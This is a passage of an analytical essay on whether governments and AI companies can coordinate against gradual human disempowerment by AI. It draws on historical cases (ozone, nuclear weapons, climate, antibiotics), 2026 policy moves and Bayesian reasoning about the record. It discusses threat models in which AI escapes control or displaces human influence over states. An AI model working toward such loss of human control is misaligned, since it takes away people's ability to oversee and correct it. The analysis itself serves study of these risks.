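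This directly challenges the mobilization claim. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the stakes may never become widely known, and people who knew them would still face a collective-action problem.

Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene. They suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Governments could also tax revenue from AI and require human oversight of critical decisions. They expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment.

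Each step describes a real incentive, but they don't estimate how likely the whole sequence is. Andrew Critch, a researcher whose work they cite, estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's judgement, and no data yet exist to test it.

### Jedlička's critique

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks such scenarios leave out too much of how societies respond to disruptive technology. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he points out that feedback in these scenarios always makes matters worse, whereas he expects some feedback to slow AI down. People who lose their jobs may organise, and people who feel that a machine is restricting their freedom often resist. Countries will also differ, and the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may absorb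 the shock better than the United States.

He adds that fear of AI can change how it develops before the most powerful systems exist. If enough people believe that AI is about to take over, they may force governments to restrict it, which would make the prediction false. Schubert made the same point about warnings in general. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for when reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

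Part of this criticism is unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation at length and explain why a state with automated police could stop a revolt before it grew. But they say little about how political conflict over AI would develop, and a scenario in which almost nobody fights back is hard to believe.

Jedlička's historical examples show that people do fight back. In 1811 and 1812, the Luddites, English textile workers, broke the machines that threatened their livelihoods. The government sent some 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The number of power looms in Britain still rose from about 2,400 in 1813 to about 100,000 twenty years later.

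Farm workers had more success in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. They destroyed threshing machines across southern England, and the courts hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that farmers did not bring the machines back on the old scale for years. The machines saved farmers little where labour was cheap, so farmers lost little by giving them up. AI may save its users far more and so be harder to give up.

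The printing press helped spread the ideas of the Reformation and so probably contributed to Europe's religious wars, but those wars did not stop people from printing. Jedlička himself writes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking revolts were often short-lived and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order.

He also mentions the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which after 148 days won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. The writers could put pressure on the studios because the studios still needed them. Much of the disagreement between Jedlička and Kulveit's group is about this kind of dependence. Strikers, taxpayers and soldiers have power because others depend on them, and AI could end that dependence. Resistance therefore has the best chance if it comes early, while people still have something to withhold. It could then establish laws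 and institutions that outlast people's economic usefulness.

Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were. But he expects people whose jobs and investments depend on AI to organise in its defence, and to have far more money.

### How well people know the stakes

In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25 per cent said the same of its benefits. The most common reason for concern was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships, which is close to part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. According to Jedlička, surveys as recent as 2026 still show the public divided over how AI will affect jobs, trust and government.

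Another Pew survey, from April 2025, found that 64 per cent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 per cent of AI experts. But people can expect job losses from AI without expecting citizens to lose control over the state.

Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern various dangers deserved. The table shows how many answered "substantial" or "extreme".

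| Danger | Share of researchers |
| --- | --- |
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Researchers therefore largely agreed on several of the dangers that the disempowerment argument combines, but the survey had no question about the argument itself. Some respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5 per cent. The question did not distinguish a sudden AI takeover from a slow loss of influence. Other respondents estimated the chance of this happening because people can't control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes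 it, so these figures are rough guesses at best.

Experts don't always know the main arguments either. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources.

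These surveys predate the large advances of 2026, and opinions may have changed since. They suggest that both experts and the public know AI could be dangerous, but agree much more about misuse than about gradual disempowerment. The mobilization claim has therefore not yet been fully tested on structural AI risk. The people who build AI are a partial exception, because many have publicly described the competition between their companies as a danger.

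### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They added that society might need more time, but that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

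According to Notebookcheck, two non-profits ran the campaign, and the signatories included Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies later endorsed the statement.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no single company could risk slowing down alone. If the companies are in an assurance game instead, they mainly need a way to check on one another, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they also need penalties. Signing a letter is too easy to show which game they are in. But each company can at least learn from the signatures that people at its competitors are worried too, which is partly why John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, signed.

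The employees asked only for mechanisms for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) found the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". This wording probably helped attract so many signatures, but it also means that signing committed nobody to much.

### Government testing and the White House accord

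The US government had already begun to arrange tests of new models. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, companies can let the government test an advanced model up to 30 days before its public release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials went over the details with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

The government has also forced companies to hold back models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. A government can evidently restrain companies in its own country within weeks if it wants to, though these actions controlled only individual releases and not the race itself.

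On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

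Voluntary policies can also loosen under competition. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic's proposals let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor reaches the same level of capability without those safeguards. He finds that company policies concentrate on preventing disasters and leave out how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. He attributes this omission partly to free riding. He proposes a public registry where companies and governments would file their response plans in advance, so they could find the gaps before a crisis.

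### Amodei's proposals and a six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines a proposed US law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new model, submit it to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a dangerous model. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The wait is meant to keep AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can follow.

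Amodei also announced two voluntary steps. Anthropic would try a 14-day version of the waiting period, and it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A reader there added that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving its models to making them safer.

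The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of these steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that postponing the training run while Anthropic's research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, perhaps slightly more. The waiting periods would cause a longer delay because they would apply to one model after another.

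| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The second row also assumes the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

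Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because a delay may be expensive for the company that makes it and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. One would expect this of a structural risk, which a single company can do little to reduce.

Their larger disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland believes safety requires many years of slower progress. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down for that long without losing its lead. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would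 resume development as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei also favours coordination with China on safety, but most of his plan concerns the United States.

Amodei wants Anthropic's strategy to create a "race to the top", in which responsible companies attract the best staff and competitors then copy their practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, and he considers even Anthropic's best practices far from adequate.

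None of these proposals had become law by early December. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as power in Washington is about to shift, and that states have led on regulation so far. Amodei wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas.

### The UN panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts are to summarise the research each year, without recommending particular policies or covering military uses. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

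Governments have set up a scientific panel on AI while still waiting for the one on antimicrobial resistance. The AI panel could help with structural risk by giving countries a common account of the dangers, as the IPCC does for the climate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought coordination also requires agreed limits, the technical means to monitor them and the political means to punish violations. The panel can provide none of these, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, opposed its appointment.

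### What the measures are aimed at

Most of the measures that governments and companies have adopted or proposed deal with misuse and accidents.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US testing before release | Voluntary | Misuse and accidents |
| White House accord | Voluntary, six companies | Misuse and accidents |
| Risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators | Proposed as law; Anthropic already has embedded evaluators | Misuse and accidents |
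| Six-week training delay | Under way at Anthropic | Misuse and accidents |
| Waiting period between models | Proposed as law; Anthropic is trying 14 days | Accidents, and the race if it binds every company |
| International tools for pacing AI | Requested by employees | The race between companies and countries |
| UN scientific panel | Appointed | Shared knowledge of all non-military risks |

Only the waiting period and the pacing tools would directly change the competition between developers. Gradual disempowerment would come mostly from competition between the companies and governments that use AI, which could keep replacing people with existing models. Amodei's five principles don't include the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues suggest for this, such as taxes on AI revenue and requirements for human decision-making. Slower AI development could still help indirectly by giving unions,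 courts and parliaments more time to act while employers and governments still depend on people.

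## What the cases share and how far they carry over to AI

Governments succeeded on ozone but fell short on the other three historical dangers. Whether they succeed on AI depends partly on what it has in common with each. The table compares AI with all four on features that help explain the earlier outcomes.

| | Climate change | Antimicrobial resistance | Nuclear weapons | Ozone depletion | Structural AI risk |
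| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who suffers | Mostly poor countries and later generations | Patients everywhere | Potentially everyone, including those who decide | Everyone, including voters in rich countries | Potentially everyone, including developers |
| Who gains from delay | Producers and users of fossil fuels | Farmers, drug sellers, patients who want a quick cure | Arms makers, governments that rely on deterrence | A few chemical companies, for a while | Developers, investors, employers, rival states |
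| Who decides | Nearly 200 governments, a few of them large emitters | Millions of doctors, farmers and patients | Nine governments | A few producers and their governments | A few developers and two leading states, but millions of users |
| Is there a substitute? | Yes for electricity, less so elsewhere | Partly: vaccines and hygiene | None that deters as strongly | Yes | Human work, often slower and dearer |
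| Can others check compliance? | Mostly | Poorly in most countries | Launchers yes, warheads hardly | Mostly, from air samples | Large training runs perhaps, everyday use hardly |
| Does delay weaken the power to respond? | A little | Yes, as drugs stop working | Little, unless war comes | Little | Possibly a great deal |

The AI column covers two problems. The first is slowing the development of the most advanced systems. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems, so this problem resembles the ozone and nuclear cases, where few actors had to agree. The second is gradual disempowerment, which depends on millions of users and so is more like antibiotic resistance, which comes from millions of prescriptions.

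Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, tried to quantify such comparisons by rating each problem on five conditions: how many actors there are, how much each harms the others, how much each gains by not cooperating, how much everyone loses as a result, and how hard it is to enforce an agreement. Each rating has a value of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and the index is the fifth root of their product. Antibiotic resistance scores 398, climate change and nuclear rivalry 1,000 each, and AI at or above human level 3,981.

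AI's large lead over climate change comes from three rating steps, each of which is one person's judgement, because raising one rating by a single step multiplies the index by about 1.6. Bank runs also score 1,000, yet governments largely ended them among ordinary depositors by insuring deposits. A high score is therefore weak evidence about whether somebody will find a remedy.

### The argument and the dispute over the record

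The argument from past failures to AI has two premises: that humanity has responded inadequately to grave dangers it knew about, and that structural AI risk resembles those dangers in the respects that mattered. If both are true, nobody should assume that humanity will coordinate adequately on AI. This conclusion is modest enough that someone who thinks coordination will probably succeed can accept it.

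In *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris presented the dispute over the historical record as a conversation between himself and an optimist. Shlegeris pointed to near misses and reckless decisions in nuclear history, such as the Soviet "dead hand" system for launching a retaliatory strike. The optimist asked instead what people could have bet on in 1945, such as how many nuclear weapons anyone would fire in anger over the next fifty years, which turned out to be none.

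Shlegeris admitted that he would have lost the bet on whether there would be a nuclear attack, but thought he would have won most bets on whether governments would behave recklessly. He might have given a 30 per cent chance of no nuclear attack. He supposed that he would also have given a 30 per cent chance to several reckless acts that did happen, and that the optimist would have given them only 5 per cent. On these figures, even an optimist who had been certain there would be no attack would have given that outcome only 3.3 times the probability Shlegeris did, while Shlegeris would have given each reckless act 6 times the probability the optimist did. The optimist replied that only the bet on nuclear attack was about what they both cared about.

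David Manheim, a reader, disputed the other bets too. Anyone who had bet every year against new steps to reduce the risk would have lost several times, because governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, missile limits and an inspection system.

The optimist also argued that climate change will make the world only a few per cent worse off, and that people do better when the stakes are high. Shlegeris answered that governments do too little even about a problem of that size. He also saw no sign that they had handled nuclear weapons noticeably better than smaller problems.

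In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the possibility that governments never got rid of the nuclear danger because it was not great enough, and that a greater one would have given them the will. He called this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". A more dangerous technology may strengthen the will to control it, but it may also give states stronger reasons to use it or to stay out of an agreement.

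Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who largely shared the optimist's view, thought the lack of really bad failures so far meant that some unknown filter makes them unlikely. But he applied this mainly to accidents, because nearly everyone wants to prevent those, whereas some people may want a conflict. His optimism applies poorly to structural AI risk, which needs no accident and is driven by competition that continues because many of those involved gain from it.

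### What four cases can show

A simple calculation shows how much the record might count as evidence. Suppose that on a hopeful hypothesis humanity deals adequately with 90 per cent of the grave dangers it knows about, and on a sceptical one with 40 per cent. The chance of three failures and one success, in the order listed here, is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009 on the hopeful hypothesis and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0864 on the sceptical one. The record therefore favours the sceptical hypothesis by 96 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would have put the chance of an adequate response to the next danger at 65 per cent before seeing the record, and at 41 per cent after.

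This result is far too strong, mainly because the three failures are not a representative sample. If an author picks cases for their outcomes, the outcomes are not evidence, because the author would have picked the same cases whichever hypothesis was true.

The result then depends on how many other cases the list leaves out. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the sceptical hypothesis by 6, and each success divides them by 2.25. Six more successes besides ozone would be enough to make the hopeful hypothesis more likely. Some are easy to name. Countries eradicated smallpox, stopped selling leaded petrol for cars, and in Europe and North America sharply reduced the sulphur pollution that causes acid rain. But the list also leaves out failures, such as tobacco and overfishing, and each of these cancels out more than two successes.

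The calculation also treats the three failures as independent, but they happened in the same decades, often under the same governments, and in a world where nobody can enforce agreements between states. If they share enough causes to count as one failure, the odds fall to 2.7 to 1. However, if the shared cause is the lack of an enforcer, coordination on AI faces the same problem, and the failures may be stronger evidence about AI than about dangers in general.

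Finally, none of the three cases was a complete failure. The two largest nuclear powers scrapped most of their warheads, projected warming has fallen since 2015, and people of a given age are less likely to die of a resistant infection than they were in 1990. If a half-success counts as half a failure and half a success, it multiplies the odds by the square root of 6/2.25, or about 1.6.

| How the three disappointing cases count | Odds for the sceptical hypothesis | Chance of an adequate response next time |
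| --- | --- | --- |
| Three separate failures | 96 to 1 | 41% |
| Two failures, with nuclear weapons as a half-success | 26 to 1 | 42% |
| One failure, because they share causes | 2.7 to 1 | 54% |
| Three half-successes | 1.9 to 1 | 57% |
| One half-success | 0.7 to 1 | 69% |
| No evidence (nor is ozone), because someone chose them all for their outcomes | 1 to 1 | 65% |

The figures of 90 and 40 per cent are illustrative, and the result also depends on the starting point. A person who at first thought the hopeful hypothesis ten times as likely would put the chance of successful coordination on the next danger at 45 per cent on the first row and 85 per cent on the last. So the record alone should not convince a confident optimist that coordination on AI will fail. But even on the last row, this optimist would see a 15 per cent chance of failure, which is too high to ignore if the loss could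 be permanent.

### Survivorship

The nuclear record may also look better than it should because only survivors can study it. Bostrom wrote that humanity has avoided inventing something that destroys it because "we have just been lucky", not because it was careful. He cited a 2013 estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, though he noted that prominent scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was very low throughout.

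In the discussion of Shlegeris's post, Lukas Finnveden used invented numbers to work out the effect of survivorship. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling nuclear weapons.

| Outcome | If competent | If incompetent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone survives | 70% | 10% |
| Only 5% of people survive | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone dies | 10% | 70% |

We live in a world where everyone survived. That outcome is seven times as likely if humanity is competent as it would be if humanity were not, so an ordinary calculation raises the chance that humanity is competent from 50 to 87.5 per cent.

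Some philosophers object that we could never have observed a world in which everyone died, so we should compare only the survivors. If humanity is competent, 99 per cent of survivors live in an intact world. If it is incompetent, 91 per cent do, because a world in which only 5 per cent survive contains few people. We are therefore likely to find ourselves in an intact world on either hypothesis, and doing so raises the chance that humanity is competent only to 52 per cent.

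Other philosophers reply that our existence is evidence for hypotheses under which more people survive, which brings the answer back to 87.5 per cent. Finnveden leaned towards this view, partly because the rival method depends on an arbitrary choice about whom to count as an observer.

The dispute matters only for dangers that leave almost nobody alive. Shah pointed out that a catastrophe killing 10 per cent of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it, and no man-made danger has yet killed that many. Survivorship therefore does little to distort the record on climate change, antibiotics or ozone, but it could distort any confidence people later draw from having survived powerful AI.

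### Reasons to expect AI to be easier

Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they all depend on the same supply chain. The Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. This concentration differs from the climate case, where no treaty could have worked by controlling one factory's output. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) stresses that states still have great power over markets, infrastructure, strategic supplies and the companies themselves.

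Controlling AI through the chip supply may become less effective, though. Dasdan notes that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model caught up with leading models in reasoning in early 2025 with far more efficient training. Limiting chips also restrains developers more than users.

Developers also have more reason to fear the harm than coal companies do, because a company that loses control of its AI could be among the victims. Suppose a developer would gain 10 units by building a powerful system first and lose 100 if the system escaped control. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of losing control is above 9 per cent. But if a rival will build an equally dangerous system anyway, the developer faces the same risk either way and would only give up the 10 units by holding back. Fear of the harm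 can turn the race into an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to hold back if the others do, but developers still need some way to trust one another.

A race between countries to build superintelligence may also be less inevitable than people assume. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race. If they are right, the United States could help prevent a race by not provoking one, though this would be harder once China had committed itself.

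Competition doesn't always ruin safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that drug companies compete fiercely but rarely by skimping on safety tests, because regulators can refuse to approve a drug and patients can sue. This protection is imperfect, and the paper also describes how OxyContin's makers marketed the painkiller aggressively although they knew it was addictive. Still, drug regulation shows that a government can raise the minimum standard for a whole industry. It can do the same for AI companies, at least within its borders.

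Governments have sometimes cooperated without being able to fully check each other's compliance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that researchers who see no way to formally verify an AI agreement look instead to norms, openness and confidence-building measures, as nuclear rivals did. The unverified nuclear cuts of 1991 are an encouraging example, although neither side had much to gain by cheating at the time.

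### Reasons to expect AI to be harder

AI offers far larger private gains than CFCs did. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes AI as posing a risk of extinction, as nuclear and biological weapons do, while limits on it could mean lost income, as environmental rules can. Bostrom considers an action that would save each person who takes it a share of their yearly income, but would devastate civilization if half the world's people took it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of them. An employer may save much more than that by replacing a department with AI.

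Speed is another problem. The ozone treaty came 28 months after the paper that reported the ozone hole, which was fast for diplomacy. In AI, Amodei and his critics argue over waiting periods of 60 to 90 days. If governments took 28 months to negotiate an AI treaty, the systems under discussion might be obsolete by the time they finished.

People also disagree about the stakes. Grey and Segerie attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement on the danger, available substitutes, and payments that made the treaty fair to poorer countries, none of which AI has yet. According to Chesterman, climate action is difficult even though scientists broadly agree, while the challenge of AI is moving faster and there is no consensus. He believes major changes in global institutions require a crisis, as the League of Nations required the First World War.

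Even governments that agreed on the danger would struggle to say what a treaty should limit. Climate negotiators can count tonnes of emissions and arms negotiators can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two rivals can therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each may fear that it is falling behind. Computing power is the nearest thing to a unit, but it is a poor measure of people's influence over their institutions.

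Warnings can also speed up the race. In *People will try to make ASI*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, one of two imaginary speakers expects people to use most signs of danger as arguments for building it before a worse company or country does. This happened with nuclear weapons. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that a nuclear bomb might be possible. Bostrom recounts that the US government eventually took the warning seriously. It launched the Manhattan Project, an enormous effort to win the race to build a bomb rather than prevent it.

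AI may also weaken people's ability to respond to it, which none of the four historical dangers has done to the same degree. Jedlička expects resistance, but it will achieve less once employers and governments no longer depend on people.

### When late action is too late

Countries that start cutting emissions twenty years late will have done lasting damage, but late action is still much better than none because it limits further warming. Solar panels also became cheap while governments were missing their targets, so countries that start late have better means of cutting emissions. Some climate losses, such as extinctions, are permanent, but further losses can still be prevented.

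A permanent loss of human influence would be different, because people would need that influence to repair the damage. Grey and Segerie warn that society could come to rely on AI so heavily that reversing that reliance becomes "practically impossible, even if the risks become apparent".

Late action on AI works only if public alarm grows faster than workers and voters lose the power to force a change. Suppose alarm doubles every five years while that power halves over the same period. If political pressure is the product of the two, it stays the same however alarmed people become. If power falls faster than alarm rises, pressure is greatest at the beginning, when the fewest people see a reason to use their power.

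Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. People have won back power from governments that had excluded them for decades, as South Koreans did in 1987. But that government still needed its citizens' labour and its soldiers' obedience.

Early action has its own difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma after the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded that it is hard to change. An early rule on AI may therefore be aimed at the wrong problem, which is a reason to prefer measures that governments can reverse.

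Bostrom doubts that governments can safely wait until a danger is plain and then cooperate. They need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant country joins, another may have changed its mind. Governments could have little time between seeing a danger clearly and having to be ready for it. If the danger is one that people can deny, they could even have to be ready before it is clear.

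### Is the power to respond missing or only unused?

Someone who accepts all this may still believe that humanity could control AI if it really had to. That is a claim about a lasting ability, so it needs evidence beyond the fact that things have gone well so far. A commenter on Shlegeris's post compared coordination with poker. Anyone can win once by luck, but calling someone good at poker means that something about them made them win in the past and will probably make them win again.

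Bostrom calls the present world order a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake, and people have very different motives. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

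Gradual disempowerment resembles a vulnerability that Bostrom calls "worse global warming", in which many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful and the combined harm is catastrophic. His general remedy is much stronger global governance, along with much more surveillance for dangers that individuals could cause. He acknowledges that both could help a despotic government stay in power. That drawback is especially serious here, because Kulveit and colleagues fear, among other things, a state that can watch everyone and no longer needs its citizens.

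Chesterman instead questions who would use the power. He found the word "we" more than 400 times in a book on AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, and objects that the word hides the differences between those who could act. States can restrict chips and companies, while companies decide what to build and when to release it. It is true that humanity could stop a dangerous AI race, but saying so leaves out the difficulty of getting rival states and companies to act together.

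In the 50-state example, all the states could have cut their emissions at any time. If that is enough for latent control, then every group in a prisoner's dilemma has it, and no failure could count against the claim. The claim can help predict the future only if it also specifies what would lead the actors to use their power.

A testable version would name the trigger, the actors, the action and the deadline in advance. For example, someone might predict that if an AI system causes a disaster that kills a thousand people, the United States and China will agree within a year to inspect each other's largest data centres. If the disaster happens and the year passes without an agreement, the prediction has failed, and its author can't defend it by saying that a larger disaster would have been enough.

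Past triggers have had mixed results. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline and test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. After Covid-19 had killed millions, the World Health Organization's members took about three and a half years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in May 2025 with the rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines still unsettled. These cases suggest that two governments may already be able to take steps they have not taken that benefit both and require little sacrifice, but they are weaker evidence that all governments together can quickly share out large burdens.

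Waiting for a disaster is a dangerous way to test the claim, since the first one might be irreversible. Governments could run inexpensive tests now, such as letting foreign inspectors into one data centre or rehearsing a joint halt to a training run. If they refuse even these, cost is unlikely to be the reason. The United States and Russia let the New START treaty expire even though they already had agreed limits and trained inspectors. For AI, by contrast, much of the equipment for checking an agreement does not exist yet, which is why the employees who signed the July letter asked governments to help develop it.
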